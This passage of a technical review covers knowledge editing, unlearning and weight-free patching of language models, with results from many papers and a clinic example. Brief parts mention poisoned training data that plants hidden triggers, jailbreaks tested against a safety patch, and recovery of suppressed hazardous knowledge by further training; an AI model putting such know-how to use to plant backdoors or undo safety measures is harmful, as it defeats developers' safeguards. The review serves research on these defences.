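- MEMIT, used one fact at a time, ignores earlier edits. Each update can be as large as the first, so the limit on the total change grows in proportion to t.
- AlphaEdit adds earlier keys to the matrix that it inverts. That matrix grows with t, so the size of each new update shrinks roughly as 1/t. The limit grows as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about 1 + log t.
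- A batch-equivalent editor gives the weights that one joint calculation over all t edits would give. The sum of the requested changes grows with t, but so does the matrix that divides it, and the limit stays constant.

After 10,000 edits, these limits are about 10,000, 10 and 1 times their values after a single edit. They depend on the keys and the gaps between old and new values staying bounded, but near a collapse both grow with the weights. In one experiment with a version of MEMIT that did track earlier keys, the model's weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as its performance on a test of language understanding fell.

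The batch-equivalent editor avoided this collapse. With Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, it still succeeded on 91.3% of CounterFact edits after 10,000 one-at-a-time updates, compared with 98.8% after 1,000. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded questions. The equivalence is exact only if edits to one layer do not alter the keys that reach another, and in standard MEMIT, they do. For editors that ignored earlier edits, trimming each update after calculating it delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

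### Lifelong normalisation

Methods that have sustained far more edits share a different technique, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the editor combines the layer's input with the gradient at its output in one vector z. It keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of these vectors over every edit so far, and rescales each new one:

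z̃ = (z − m) / σ

It then calculates the weight change from the rescaled values, with a penalty on large updates.

Subtracting the mean removes whatever most edits have in common. Without this step, a shared component of size 1 in each edit would add up to 10,000 after 10,000 edits. The same number of updates of size 1 at right angles to one another would add up to only 100, the square root of 10,000, and would interfere less with each other. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, updates for unrelated facts approach right angles on average as the running statistics become more accurate. This also explains why, to their surprise, later edits worked better when the model had already received the earlier ones.

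Their editor, StableEdit, starts with thousands of practice edits to make the statistics reliable, and also corrects for correlations between the gradient's dimensions. When they removed normalisation from it, the success rate after 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B fell from 78.9% to 39.1%. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the other scores returned to their original levels too, so the edits had stopped having any effect in that test, although the researchers describe the result as a collapse.

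The table shows the most edits for which these studies report stable results. The first row is for Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent editor, and the other rows come from Ma and colleagues.

| Edits | Models | Editor | Success after editing (before) | Tests of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, one at a time | Qwen3-8B | Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 91.3% | Small decline |
| 20,000, in steps of 100 | Llama 3 8B | StableEdit | 90.6% (36.8%) | Close to the unedited model |
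| 500,000, in steps of 100 | Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J, Qwen2.5-7B | StableEdit | 69.2–74.5% (24.9–39.1%) | Tests stopped at 30,000 edits |
| 2 million, in steps of 100 | Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B | StableEdit, UltraEdit, RLEdit | Roughly level from 50,000 edits onwards | Tests stopped at 30,000 edits |

*UltraEdit* (2025) had already reported stable performance over 2 million edits. Because of the cost, however, it used a language model to judge answers only on a smaller dataset, and did not evaluate the models with 2 million edits this way.

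Ma and colleagues also scored answers by matching tokens, and they acknowledge that this may not fully capture whether an edit worked. Their figures for 500,000 edits therefore aren't comparable with the free-answer results from Yang and colleagues, and success in ordinary use could be much lower. All the models in the table have about eight billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

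Medical facts were harder to edit. On a collection of deliberately false statements about drugs and diseases, StableEdit succeeded on 68.8% of edits to Mistral-7B, and the change carried over to 63.5% of rewordings. Ma and colleagues had not tuned the editor for medicine, and a clinic would need a much higher success rate for edits to drug doses.

### Do locality scores measure locality?

After StableEdit made 500,000 edits to Mistral-7B, the model's locality score rose from 41.6% to 56.5%. The score measures how often the model gives the answers in the dataset, so an edited model can score higher by changing its behaviour. If the score measured how well edits leave other behaviour alone, no edited model could beat the unedited one.

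Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama 3 on 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used dataset. These questions are meant to check whether an edit leaves the model's other knowledge intact. Using a language model as the grader, they found that Llama 3's answers matched the dataset's only 33% of the time. The other questions could not show whether an edit had preserved the model's knowledge, because the model's answers already differed from the dataset's.

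Even when the model had learned a fact, only 0.5% of its answers passed an exact-match test, which rejects "MIT" if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Counting matching tokens under teacher forcing is more lenient, but it gave 40.6% for facts the model had learned and 37.6% for those it had not. Most of that score must come from how easy it is to complete a familiar phrase.

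CounterFact's locality test has a different weakness. It checks whether a neighbouring subject's correct answer remains more probable than the new answer from the edit, so it may miss cases where the model switches to a third answer.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output before and after the edit, without any reference answer. One simple measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities p that the old model gives to each possible next token with the new model's probabilities q:

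D = Σ p log(p/q)

Suppose the old model gives one drug a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The first drug is still the more likely answer, so a right-or-wrong score shows no damage, but D rises from 0 to about 0.23. When the researchers varied how strongly an editor protected other knowledge, existing scores followed this change only weakly, while measures that compare the two models followed it much more closely.

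This kind of comparison finds changes but doesn't show whether they are harmful. It also covers only the token that would follow the question, so it could miss an error later in a letter. The clinics could use it to find, with little computation, drugs for which the model's answers have shifted, and a pharmacist could then check them.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval or editing?

The simplest alternative to editing is to give the model the corrected fact with the question, either in a fixed prompt or by retrieval from a database. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compares editing with retrieval and with continued fine-tuning, using 506,035 questions based on changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. Before any update, the models failed about 82% of these questions.

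Editing methods performed poorly on updates at this scale. Retrieval could do better, even on the criteria that editing researchers use, and so could continued fine-tuning with model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained versions. Ma and colleagues later got much better results on the same dataset with an editor called StableEdit. However, they compared it only with other editors and a basic form of fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether the newest editors can match retrieval.

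Results for fine-tuning depend heavily on how it is done. After Jung and colleagues fine-tuned a few layers of Llama 3.1 on each new fact in turn, the model answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that 20,000 edits by fine-tuning reduced Mistral-7B's score on ZsRE from 44.5% to 13.7%. The more successful approach in Thede and colleagues' comparison also continued training the model, but merging helped to limit the damage.

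Retrieval adds computation to every answer, and Thede and colleagues note that it does poorly on questions that combine several facts. Ma and colleagues argue that an external memory grows larger and slower as facts accumulate, whereas an edited model stays the same size. But editing has not solved the problem of combining facts either. After 20,000 edits, StableEdit raised Mistral-7B's success rate on two-step questions only from 29.9% to 37.2%.

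To correct a single dose, the clinics should start with a line in the prompt or an entry in a database, which staff can read and which leaves the weights unchanged. Editing is more useful when the correction has to be part of the model file, for example on offline machines with no database, or when the model answers so many questions that the cost of extra prompt text matters. Editing is also fast. On Llama 3, StableEdit took about a tenth of a second per fact, compared with six seconds for AlphaEdit.

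If the clinics do edit the weights, they should keep the original file and a list of every correction. When a new correction arrives, they can apply the whole list to the original in one batch instead of editing the edited copy. They should then check the new model's free-form answers to questions that depend on the corrected dose and to questions about the same drug whose answers should not have changed.

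## Can a released model be made to forget?

Some requests to change a model involve removing an old answer without adding a new one. Suppose the clinics had fine-tuned their model on years of discharge letters, and a former patient asks them to remove one set of letters. A record company might complain that the same model recites its lyrics. A security official might worry that it can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Researchers call all three jobs "unlearning".

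### Three aims under one name

The patient wants the clinics to remove the influence of particular data. The record company wants to stop a particular output, and probably wouldn't mind if the model could still say what the song is about. The official wants to remove an ability. The model may have learned it from thousands of harmless textbooks, so there may be no set of documents to delete.

The strict definition of unlearning fits only the patient's request. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the examples to remove) and R everything else in D. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on R alone. It is approximate if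 the two distributions are close:

Dist(Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(R)) ≤ τ

Here Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is the largest distance allowed. A popular version requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other.

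This definition has some awkward consequences. A correctly unlearned model may still describe the patient's case if a newspaper in R also reported it. A model that refuses every question about the patient fails the definition, because a retrained model wouldn't behave that way. The definition also covers skills. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If that data made the model better at mathematics, unlearning it should make the model worse again, even on problems that weren't in the data.

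Retraining on R meets the definition automatically, but few people can do it. It would mean paying for most of the original training again, and the training pipeline or the records of where the data came from may be missing. Someone who has only downloaded the weights usually has no access to D. The clinics have an easier case because the letters entered the model only through their own fine-tuning. They can remove the letters' influence exactly by repeating the fine-tuning from the original weights without that patient's letters, which takes only one more run.

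Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers overuse the term "unlearning" and should keep it for this kind of deletion. They would use other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, for methods that make a model refuse questions, lower the probability of certain answers or scramble its activations. They object mainly to the evidence. Many researchers cite deletion rights as their motivation, then count any failure to give the old answer as success, without comparing the result with a retrained model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues had already published a paper titled *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* in 2024.

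Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use almost the reverse of the terms Yoon and colleagues propose. They call removing a specific data set "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a broader concept or behaviour. Another option is to use "unlearning" for both and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise if each label comes with its own test. Until researchers agree on the terms, a buyer has to check what a method's developers measured.

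### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Most methods that change the weights minimise a sum of two losses, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*:

J = λ₁ · L(forget) + λ₂ · L(retain)

The first loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set. The second rises if the model gets worse on a retain set, which is a sample of what it should keep. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two losses, and some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

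Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for the first loss. Ordinary training raises π(y|x), the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set by minimising the average of

log π(y|x)

The usual retain term is the ordinary training loss, −log π(y|x), averaged over the retain set.

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of answers that the model has already lost, because log π(y|x) falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its text became gibberish, even with a retain term. In their easiest test, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth training step, with or without the retain term, and then deteriorated sharply. An engineer could stop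 early, but the best step at which to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse replies. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as a worse reply with no better one beside it. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises the average of

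(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number chosen in advance. As r approaches zero, this loss approaches zero and can fall no further. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so w = 1 and the two methods push equally hard. If β = 0.1 and training has made each token of a 20-token answer ten times less likely, then r is 10⁻²⁰, r^β is 0.01 and w is about 0.02. NPO now barely pushes on that answer, while gradient ascent continues at full strength. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

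They tested both on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, a model fine-tuned only on the rest serves as the reference that the strict definition requires. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's preferences between right and wrong answers with the reference model's. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

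When researchers tried to remove 20 authors from a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the test while keeping most of the model's usefulness. With a heavier retain term, it passed even when they removed 90% of the authors. A moderate retain term also improved forgetting, perhaps because the model kept writing normal sentences with the wrong facts in them, as a retrained model would. But a high p-value means only that this test found no difference between the unlearned and retrained models, and another test might find one.

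### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU picks a layer and a random direction u. If h(t) is the layer's activation at token t and h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, the two losses are the averages of

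‖h(t) − c·u‖² on the forget set, and ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on the retain set

where c is a fixed number that sets how large the new activation should be. Training adjusts the weights of a few layers to reduce both. Text about pathogens then produces an activation that later layers can't use, while other text should produce nearly the same activation as before. Activation steering also shifts activations, but RMU stores the change in the weights, so nobody has to attach a hook.

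RMU can lower the score on the hazardous biology questions without greatly reducing general knowledge, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry. Dangerous and harmless biology share many features, so a method that does not separate them is likely to damage both.

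### From a request to a forget set

These methods all start with a forget set, the pieces of text to train against, which a real request seldom includes. The record company can name a song, but someone has to choose the text. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with CleanSlate, a test collection that covers 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books.

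A song's words appear in many places besides the official lyrics. In one training corpus, five-word sequences matching "Never Gonna Give You Up" covered 94.2% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Copies of the lyrics also turned up in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Part of the lyrics to The Weeknd's "Red Terror" was in the corpus before the song existed, because they quote a poem from 1910.

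To measure recitation, Jha and colleagues gave a model 100 characters of a work and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. They called a passage extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. Each unlearning request named 50 works. They built forget sets in two realistic ways, searching a training corpus either for documents that shared words with the works or for exact matches. To check the test, they also built a forget set from the same passages they later used for scoring.

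With the realistic forget sets, SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, removed only about 21% of the extractable passages from the requested works, on average across six models. It removed slightly more, 23% to 26%, from works outside the request. With the forget set built from the test passages, it removed 99.4% of the requested passages, but also 86.3% of the others. One model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, scored 37.6 percentage points lower on a test of reasoning.

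The choice of unlearning method mattered as much as the choice of text. The table gives averages for three models. UNDIAL trains a model to match a version of its own predictions in which the scores of the unwanted tokens have been lowered.

| Forget set | Method | Requested passages removed | Other passages removed | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by word search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
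| Found by word search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Found by word search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The searched text barely suppressed the requested works when used with SimNPO but suppressed them almost completely with UNDIAL, so searching doesn't inherently lead to weak suppression. The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set meant more training steps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of their content. But no combination in the table both suppressed the requested works strongly and spared the rest.

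Jha and colleagues suggest that the extractable passages of different works are correlated. The UNDIAL results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model became less likely to recite anything. It lost most of its recitation everywhere, yet its score on factual questions about the songs and books fell by only 2.6 points. That result might satisfy a record company, but it would be a problem for a clinic that relies on its model to quote treatment guidelines word for word.

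### Is the knowledge gone?

A model that no longer answers a direct question may still use the missing information elsewhere. Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested this in *ShadowBench* without changing the weights further after unlearning. They trained two models to forget 300 question-and-answer pairs that name their main target, Elon Musk, then asked multiple-choice questions that leave the name out. One question describes "the subject" as the founder of the Boring Company, and the correct option, out of four, says that the subject provided the idea and the money for SolarCity. They used only questions that each model had answered correctly before unlearning, by identifying Musk.

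They measured direct recall in two ways. ROUGE scores the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Perplexity, applied here to the reference answers, rises as the model finds them less likely. For the indirect questions, they recorded accuracy and a new measure, the latent entity leakage rate. This is the share of questions for which the target's name appears in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer:

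leakage rate = (questions whose reasoning contains the name) / (all questions)

Both methods in the table include a retain term. "Neighbours" are other people whom the model was supposed to remember.

| Model | Method | ROUGE, direct | Perplexity, direct | Indirect accuracy | Leakage rate | Indirect accuracy, neighbours | Perplexity, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.311 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
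| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.282 | 70 | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.112 | 2,531 | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.288 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.104 | 2.1 billion | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.130 | 6,731 | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

Under NPO, Qwen3-8B lost most of its direct recall but still answered 64.9% of the indirect questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It wrote Musk's name in its reasoning 92.2% of the time. To check whether the name mattered, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name while reasoning. Its accuracy on those questions fell to 63%. Llama-3-8B came closer to forgetting, but it did almost as badly on questions about the neighbours, and under NPO its perplexity on general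 text rose about seventeenfold.

The fall in ROUGE is poor evidence of forgetting. In a gentler NPO run on Qwen3-8B, ROUGE fell to 0.100 while the perplexity of the same answers rose only from 2.5 to 2.8, and ROUGE also fell on unrelated questions. The model seems to have changed how it phrased its answers before it lost any facts. Perplexity is better evidence, but in the run that Maharjan and Liu selected, it also rose from 3.2 to 466 on direct answers about the neighbours, the people the model was meant to remember. Qwen3-8B therefore lost direct recall of these people while keeping many indirect associations with Musk.

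The experiment also has no retrained model for comparison. A model trained without those 300 pairs would still have learned about Musk from many other sources, so the results show that NPO failed to remove the model's knowledge of him, but not that it fails the strict definition. Removing knowledge of a person is closer to what someone worried about privacy would want than meeting that definition.

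Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO test on Qwen3-8B with people from technology, tennis and film. Indirect accuracy ranged from 36.6% for well-known actors to 90.0% for lesser-known people in technology. The model never named the lesser-known people in its reasoning, but it still linked at least 60% of the facts correctly. The clinics' patient would be more like them than like Musk. A filter that searches for the patient's name would miss a reply that connects a rare diagnosis with a village and an occupation.

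A good score on TOFU doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten, either. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that several unlearning methods reached a forget quality above 0.91, but 73% to 84% of responses to adversarial prompts still leaked the targeted facts, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

One explanation is that unlearning stops a model from giving information without removing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress outputs while the knowledge remains in the model's hidden states. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, likewise classes most gradient-based methods as "behavioral suppression". ShadowBench's results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, since ShadowBench too examines only what the model writes. Further training often brings suppressed material back,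 and nobody can prove deletion by inspecting the finished weights.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 unlearning methods on the hazardous-knowledge questions, using Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. They also tested the model on virology, college biology and computer security, which it was supposed to still know. Three methods changed almost nothing. Four, including gradient ascent, reduced the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions to the level of random guessing, but did similar damage to its general knowledge.

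RMU was the most selective method. The model lost 48.4% of its original accuracy on the hazardous questions, but it also lost 27.9% on the neighbouring subjects, which a medical user needs. With NPO, the losses were 29.4% and 16.4%.

Multiple-choice questions may understate the harm, because a model can pick the right option without being able to write about the subject. Under NPO, perplexity rose by a factor of about 10³⁰ on ordinary text from the neighbouring fields but by only 10% on general text. RMU raised it about a hundredfold in the neighbouring fields and hardly at all on general text, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage from both methods.

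Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how far unlearning shifted the sensitivity of the models' weights, meaning how strongly small changes to each weight affect the model's predictions on a body of text. They calculated sensitivity by averaging the squared gradient over that text. One method, direct preference optimisation, shifted the sensitivities by 7.6% for the hazardous text and 17.8% for the neighbouring text, although accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, the sensitivity measure and the question scores gave different results for which updates were selective. The shifts in sensitivity might reflect damage that the questions didn't detect, or changes with no practical effect, and the study doesn't establish which.

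The results also depended on the model and the material. RMU had almost no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it disturbed the neighbouring text at least as much as the target. When the target was a set of novels, NPO shifted Llama's sensitivities by 13.3% for the forgotten text and only 0.03% for related text. A fictional world with its own characters and plot may be easier to isolate than a branch of biology, whose facts also support other branches.

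Unlearning can damage a model's answers to harmless questions when the prompt touches on the forgotten subject. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked a model treated with RMU which pigment makes plants green. It answered "chlorophyll", but when they added a preface about biosecurity to the same question, it produced a string of nonsense. The RMU model scored 56.4% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Its score fell to 29.4%, close to guessing, when each question followed an example from the hazardous set.

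Ling and colleagues' method, RA², moves the activations for forgotten text towards those of nearby harmless text, whereas RMU moves them in a random direction. A model treated with RA² scored 56.6% on the plain questions and 43.0% after the hazardous examples. So the prefix alone can't explain all of RMU's drop, and better-designed unlearning can avoid part of the damage. The remaining loss would still matter in a hospital, where an innocent question about a vaccine may well mention a pathogen.

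### When suppression is enough

None of these methods has been shown to make a large model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, but many requests don't need that. Yoon and colleagues, who want the strictest use of the word, agree that keeping a model from disclosing something is valuable, and often sufficient when the only goal is to control its output. The record company's complaint is about recitation, and on that measure CleanSlate's better combinations removed nearly everything the company had asked for. UNDIAL did so with little loss of general ability. Unlike a filter, suppression in the weights also stays with the file when someone copies it.

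Suppressing a fact can be safer than truly removing it. A model retrained without the fact may invent a plausible one, and Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term produced fluent but incorrect answers about the forgotten authors. They consider this a success because a retrained model would do the same. But if a nurse asked about the former patient, an invented medical history would be far worse than "I don't know". The clinics would want to repeat the fine-tuning without the letters and then train the model to decline questions about individual patients.

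The case is weaker when the harm doesn't depend on a recognisable output. An attacker can plant training data that makes a model misbehave only when it meets a certain trigger, and Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which unlearning the planted examples often failed to remove the behaviour. Suppressing dangerous abilities could stop a casual user of a hosted service, whose provider can also watch for repeated attempts, but someone who holds the weights can keep trying in private or train the model further. The surest protection is to leave the material out of the training data, which is no longer possible once the model has been released.

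## Can behaviour be patched without changing the weights?

Editing and unlearning both change the weights, which can unintentionally damage other behaviour. A patch can instead stay outside the weights, as a small file or a rule that acts on the model's input, activations or output. Anyone who has a copy of the model can then remove the patch and restore the unpatched model exactly.

### Corrections written as sentences

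In 2022, a developer who found a systematic error in a language model usually either wrote a text-matching rule or collected examples for fine-tuning. For restaurant reviews, a rule might replace the word "bomb" with "good". That rule fails on a sentence about police finding a bomb in the restaurant, and a fine-tuned model can learn the same shortcut from its examples. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the developer write the correction as a sentence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good."

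Each patch has a condition c and a consequence q. For an input x, one part of the model, the gate, estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds. Another part, the interpreter, makes a new prediction I(x, q) from the input and the consequence together. If f(x) is the original prediction, the patched one is

g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% chance of being a positive review. If the gate gives 0.9 and the interpreter gives 95%, the patched model gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. For a sentence about a police search, the gate should be close to zero, so the original prediction should barely change. When there are several patches, the system applies only the one with the highest gate value.

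The weights do change once, during initial training. Murty and colleagues trained the gate and interpreter on top of T5-large, a Google language model, using short synthetic examples. Some contained invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could find the meaning only by reading the patch. After this training, a developer could add, rewrite or delete patches without training the model again.

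In some test reviews, the customer liked the food but not the service, or the reverse. Patches that told the model which of the two to follow raised its agreement with the instruction from 52.1% to 79.6%, and 99.4% of predictions stayed the same where the patch did not apply. On reviews with slang such as "bomb", patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%, and the model made no errors on 67 sentences that used the same words literally. Pasting the patch into the input instead gave 85.2% accuracy on the slang reviews and 70.1% on the literal sentences.

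The gate was less dependable on another task, deciding from a text whether two people were married. Seven patches together raised the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 65.5 to 72.9. Used alone, six of the seven lowered it, so a developer who tested each patch separately would have discarded most of them. The gate often fired when it should not have, and the wrong patch was applied unless a better-fitting one was available. The computation also grows with the number of patches, and the system cannot combine two of them, such as one that classes caviar as food and one about overpowering food.

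Current chat models follow written conditions much better than T5 did, so the clinics could put a rule about doses directly in the system prompt. They would lose the convenience of a separate gate, which lets an engineer check whether the system treated a patch as relevant.

### A learned prefix as a safety patch

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety policy patch" made of vectors instead of sentences. The patch is a learned prefix of 50 vectors, called virtual tokens. In Llama-2-7B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, about 0.003% of the model's parameter count. The patch file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

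The patch is meant for a vendor that has released a model with a known fault and can query a safer one. The vendor may be unable to send customers the safer model, perhaps because it is too large for their connections or belongs to another company. Training the patch requires only the safer model's written answers. The safer model can belong to a different model family, but each faulty model needs its own patch.

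Training has two stages. The first teaches the patched model to imitate the safer one. For each prompt x, the safer model writes an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and training adjusts the prefix P to minimise

L₁(P) = −Σ log π(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the released model gives to the next token, and the sum runs over all tokens and prompts.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, the method from which NPO was adapted for unlearning. Each prompt now comes with a preferred answer y₊ from the safer model and a rejected answer y₋ from the unpatched one. The objective is the average over these pairs of

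L₂(P) = −log σ(βr), with r = log[π(y₊ | P, x) / π(y₊ | x)] − log[π(y₋ | P, x) / π(y₋ | x)]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Arif and colleagues set β to 0.1. A patch with no effect would have r = 0 and a loss of about 0.69 for each pair. A patch that made the preferred answer a thousand times more likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely would have an r of about 13.8 and a loss of about 0.22.

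Both stages were needed, because imitation alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level, while preference training alone reduced toxicity but badly damaged fluency. The researchers also discarded weak pairs. For toxicity, they kept a pair only if the preferred answer scored at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.3. The Llama-2-7B patch needed 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor.

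The table compares four versions of each model, and lower scores are better throughout. The toxicity score is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The gender bias score is the share of generated sentences that contained a gendered word. The refusal score is the share of 320 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The plain instruction was a short sentence such as "Generate safe responses."

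| Fault | Model | Unpatched | Plain instruction | Patched | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gender bias | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gender bias | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender bias | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
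| Refusal | Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The patch did better than the plain instruction in every row, and on toxicity it twice did better than the model it was meant to imitate. But the size of the toxicity gain is uncertain. In a separate experiment, also with Llama-2-7B and 25 continuations per prompt, 43% of prompts had a toxic continuation with a toxicity patch applied, which is hard to reconcile with 12.5%.

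The bias results are weaker than they first appear in the table. With the patch, Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, but its underlying preference between male and female words only went from 0.45 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 means balance. The safer model reached 0.14. Arif and colleagues also print two sample outputs from the patched Vicuna-7B, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting. Both describe the friend as social, outgoing and eager to learn, in the same words. Two samples are weak evidence, but the patch may have removed some of the bias by substituting a stock description.

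The refusal patch also resisted three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), which had all worked every time on the unpatched models. But these tests included only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would also score 0%. Arif and colleagues report general-knowledge scores only for the toxicity patch. That patch lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 points for Llama-3-8B. Aya-23-8B, where the patch had suppressed toxicity most strongly, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

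As limits, the researchers name the need for a reasonably safe reference model and the open question of stronger adaptive attacks. They see patches as a complement to full safety training. They also tried to give one model several patches, which is where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down:

| Llama-2-7B with | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% |
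| Toxicity patch, then the same vectors trained further on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed in | 58% |
| Toxicity patch with a bias patch trained and added after it | 83% |
| Average of separate toxicity and bias patches | 100% |

Adding refusal as a third aim raised the figure to 85% for the single retrained patch and 93% for the stack. With an average of three separate patches, the model gave safe replies to 8% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the 10% with no patch. The paper's conclusion recommends combining patches by simple concatenation, but these results do not support that.

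A low-rank update trained on the same data did slightly better than the prefix on toxicity, with an average worst-case score of 0.21 against 0.24. But it slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by only 2.5%. The model's owner can avoid that slowdown by adding the update to the weights, but then the update is no longer a separate patch.

### Steering as a repair

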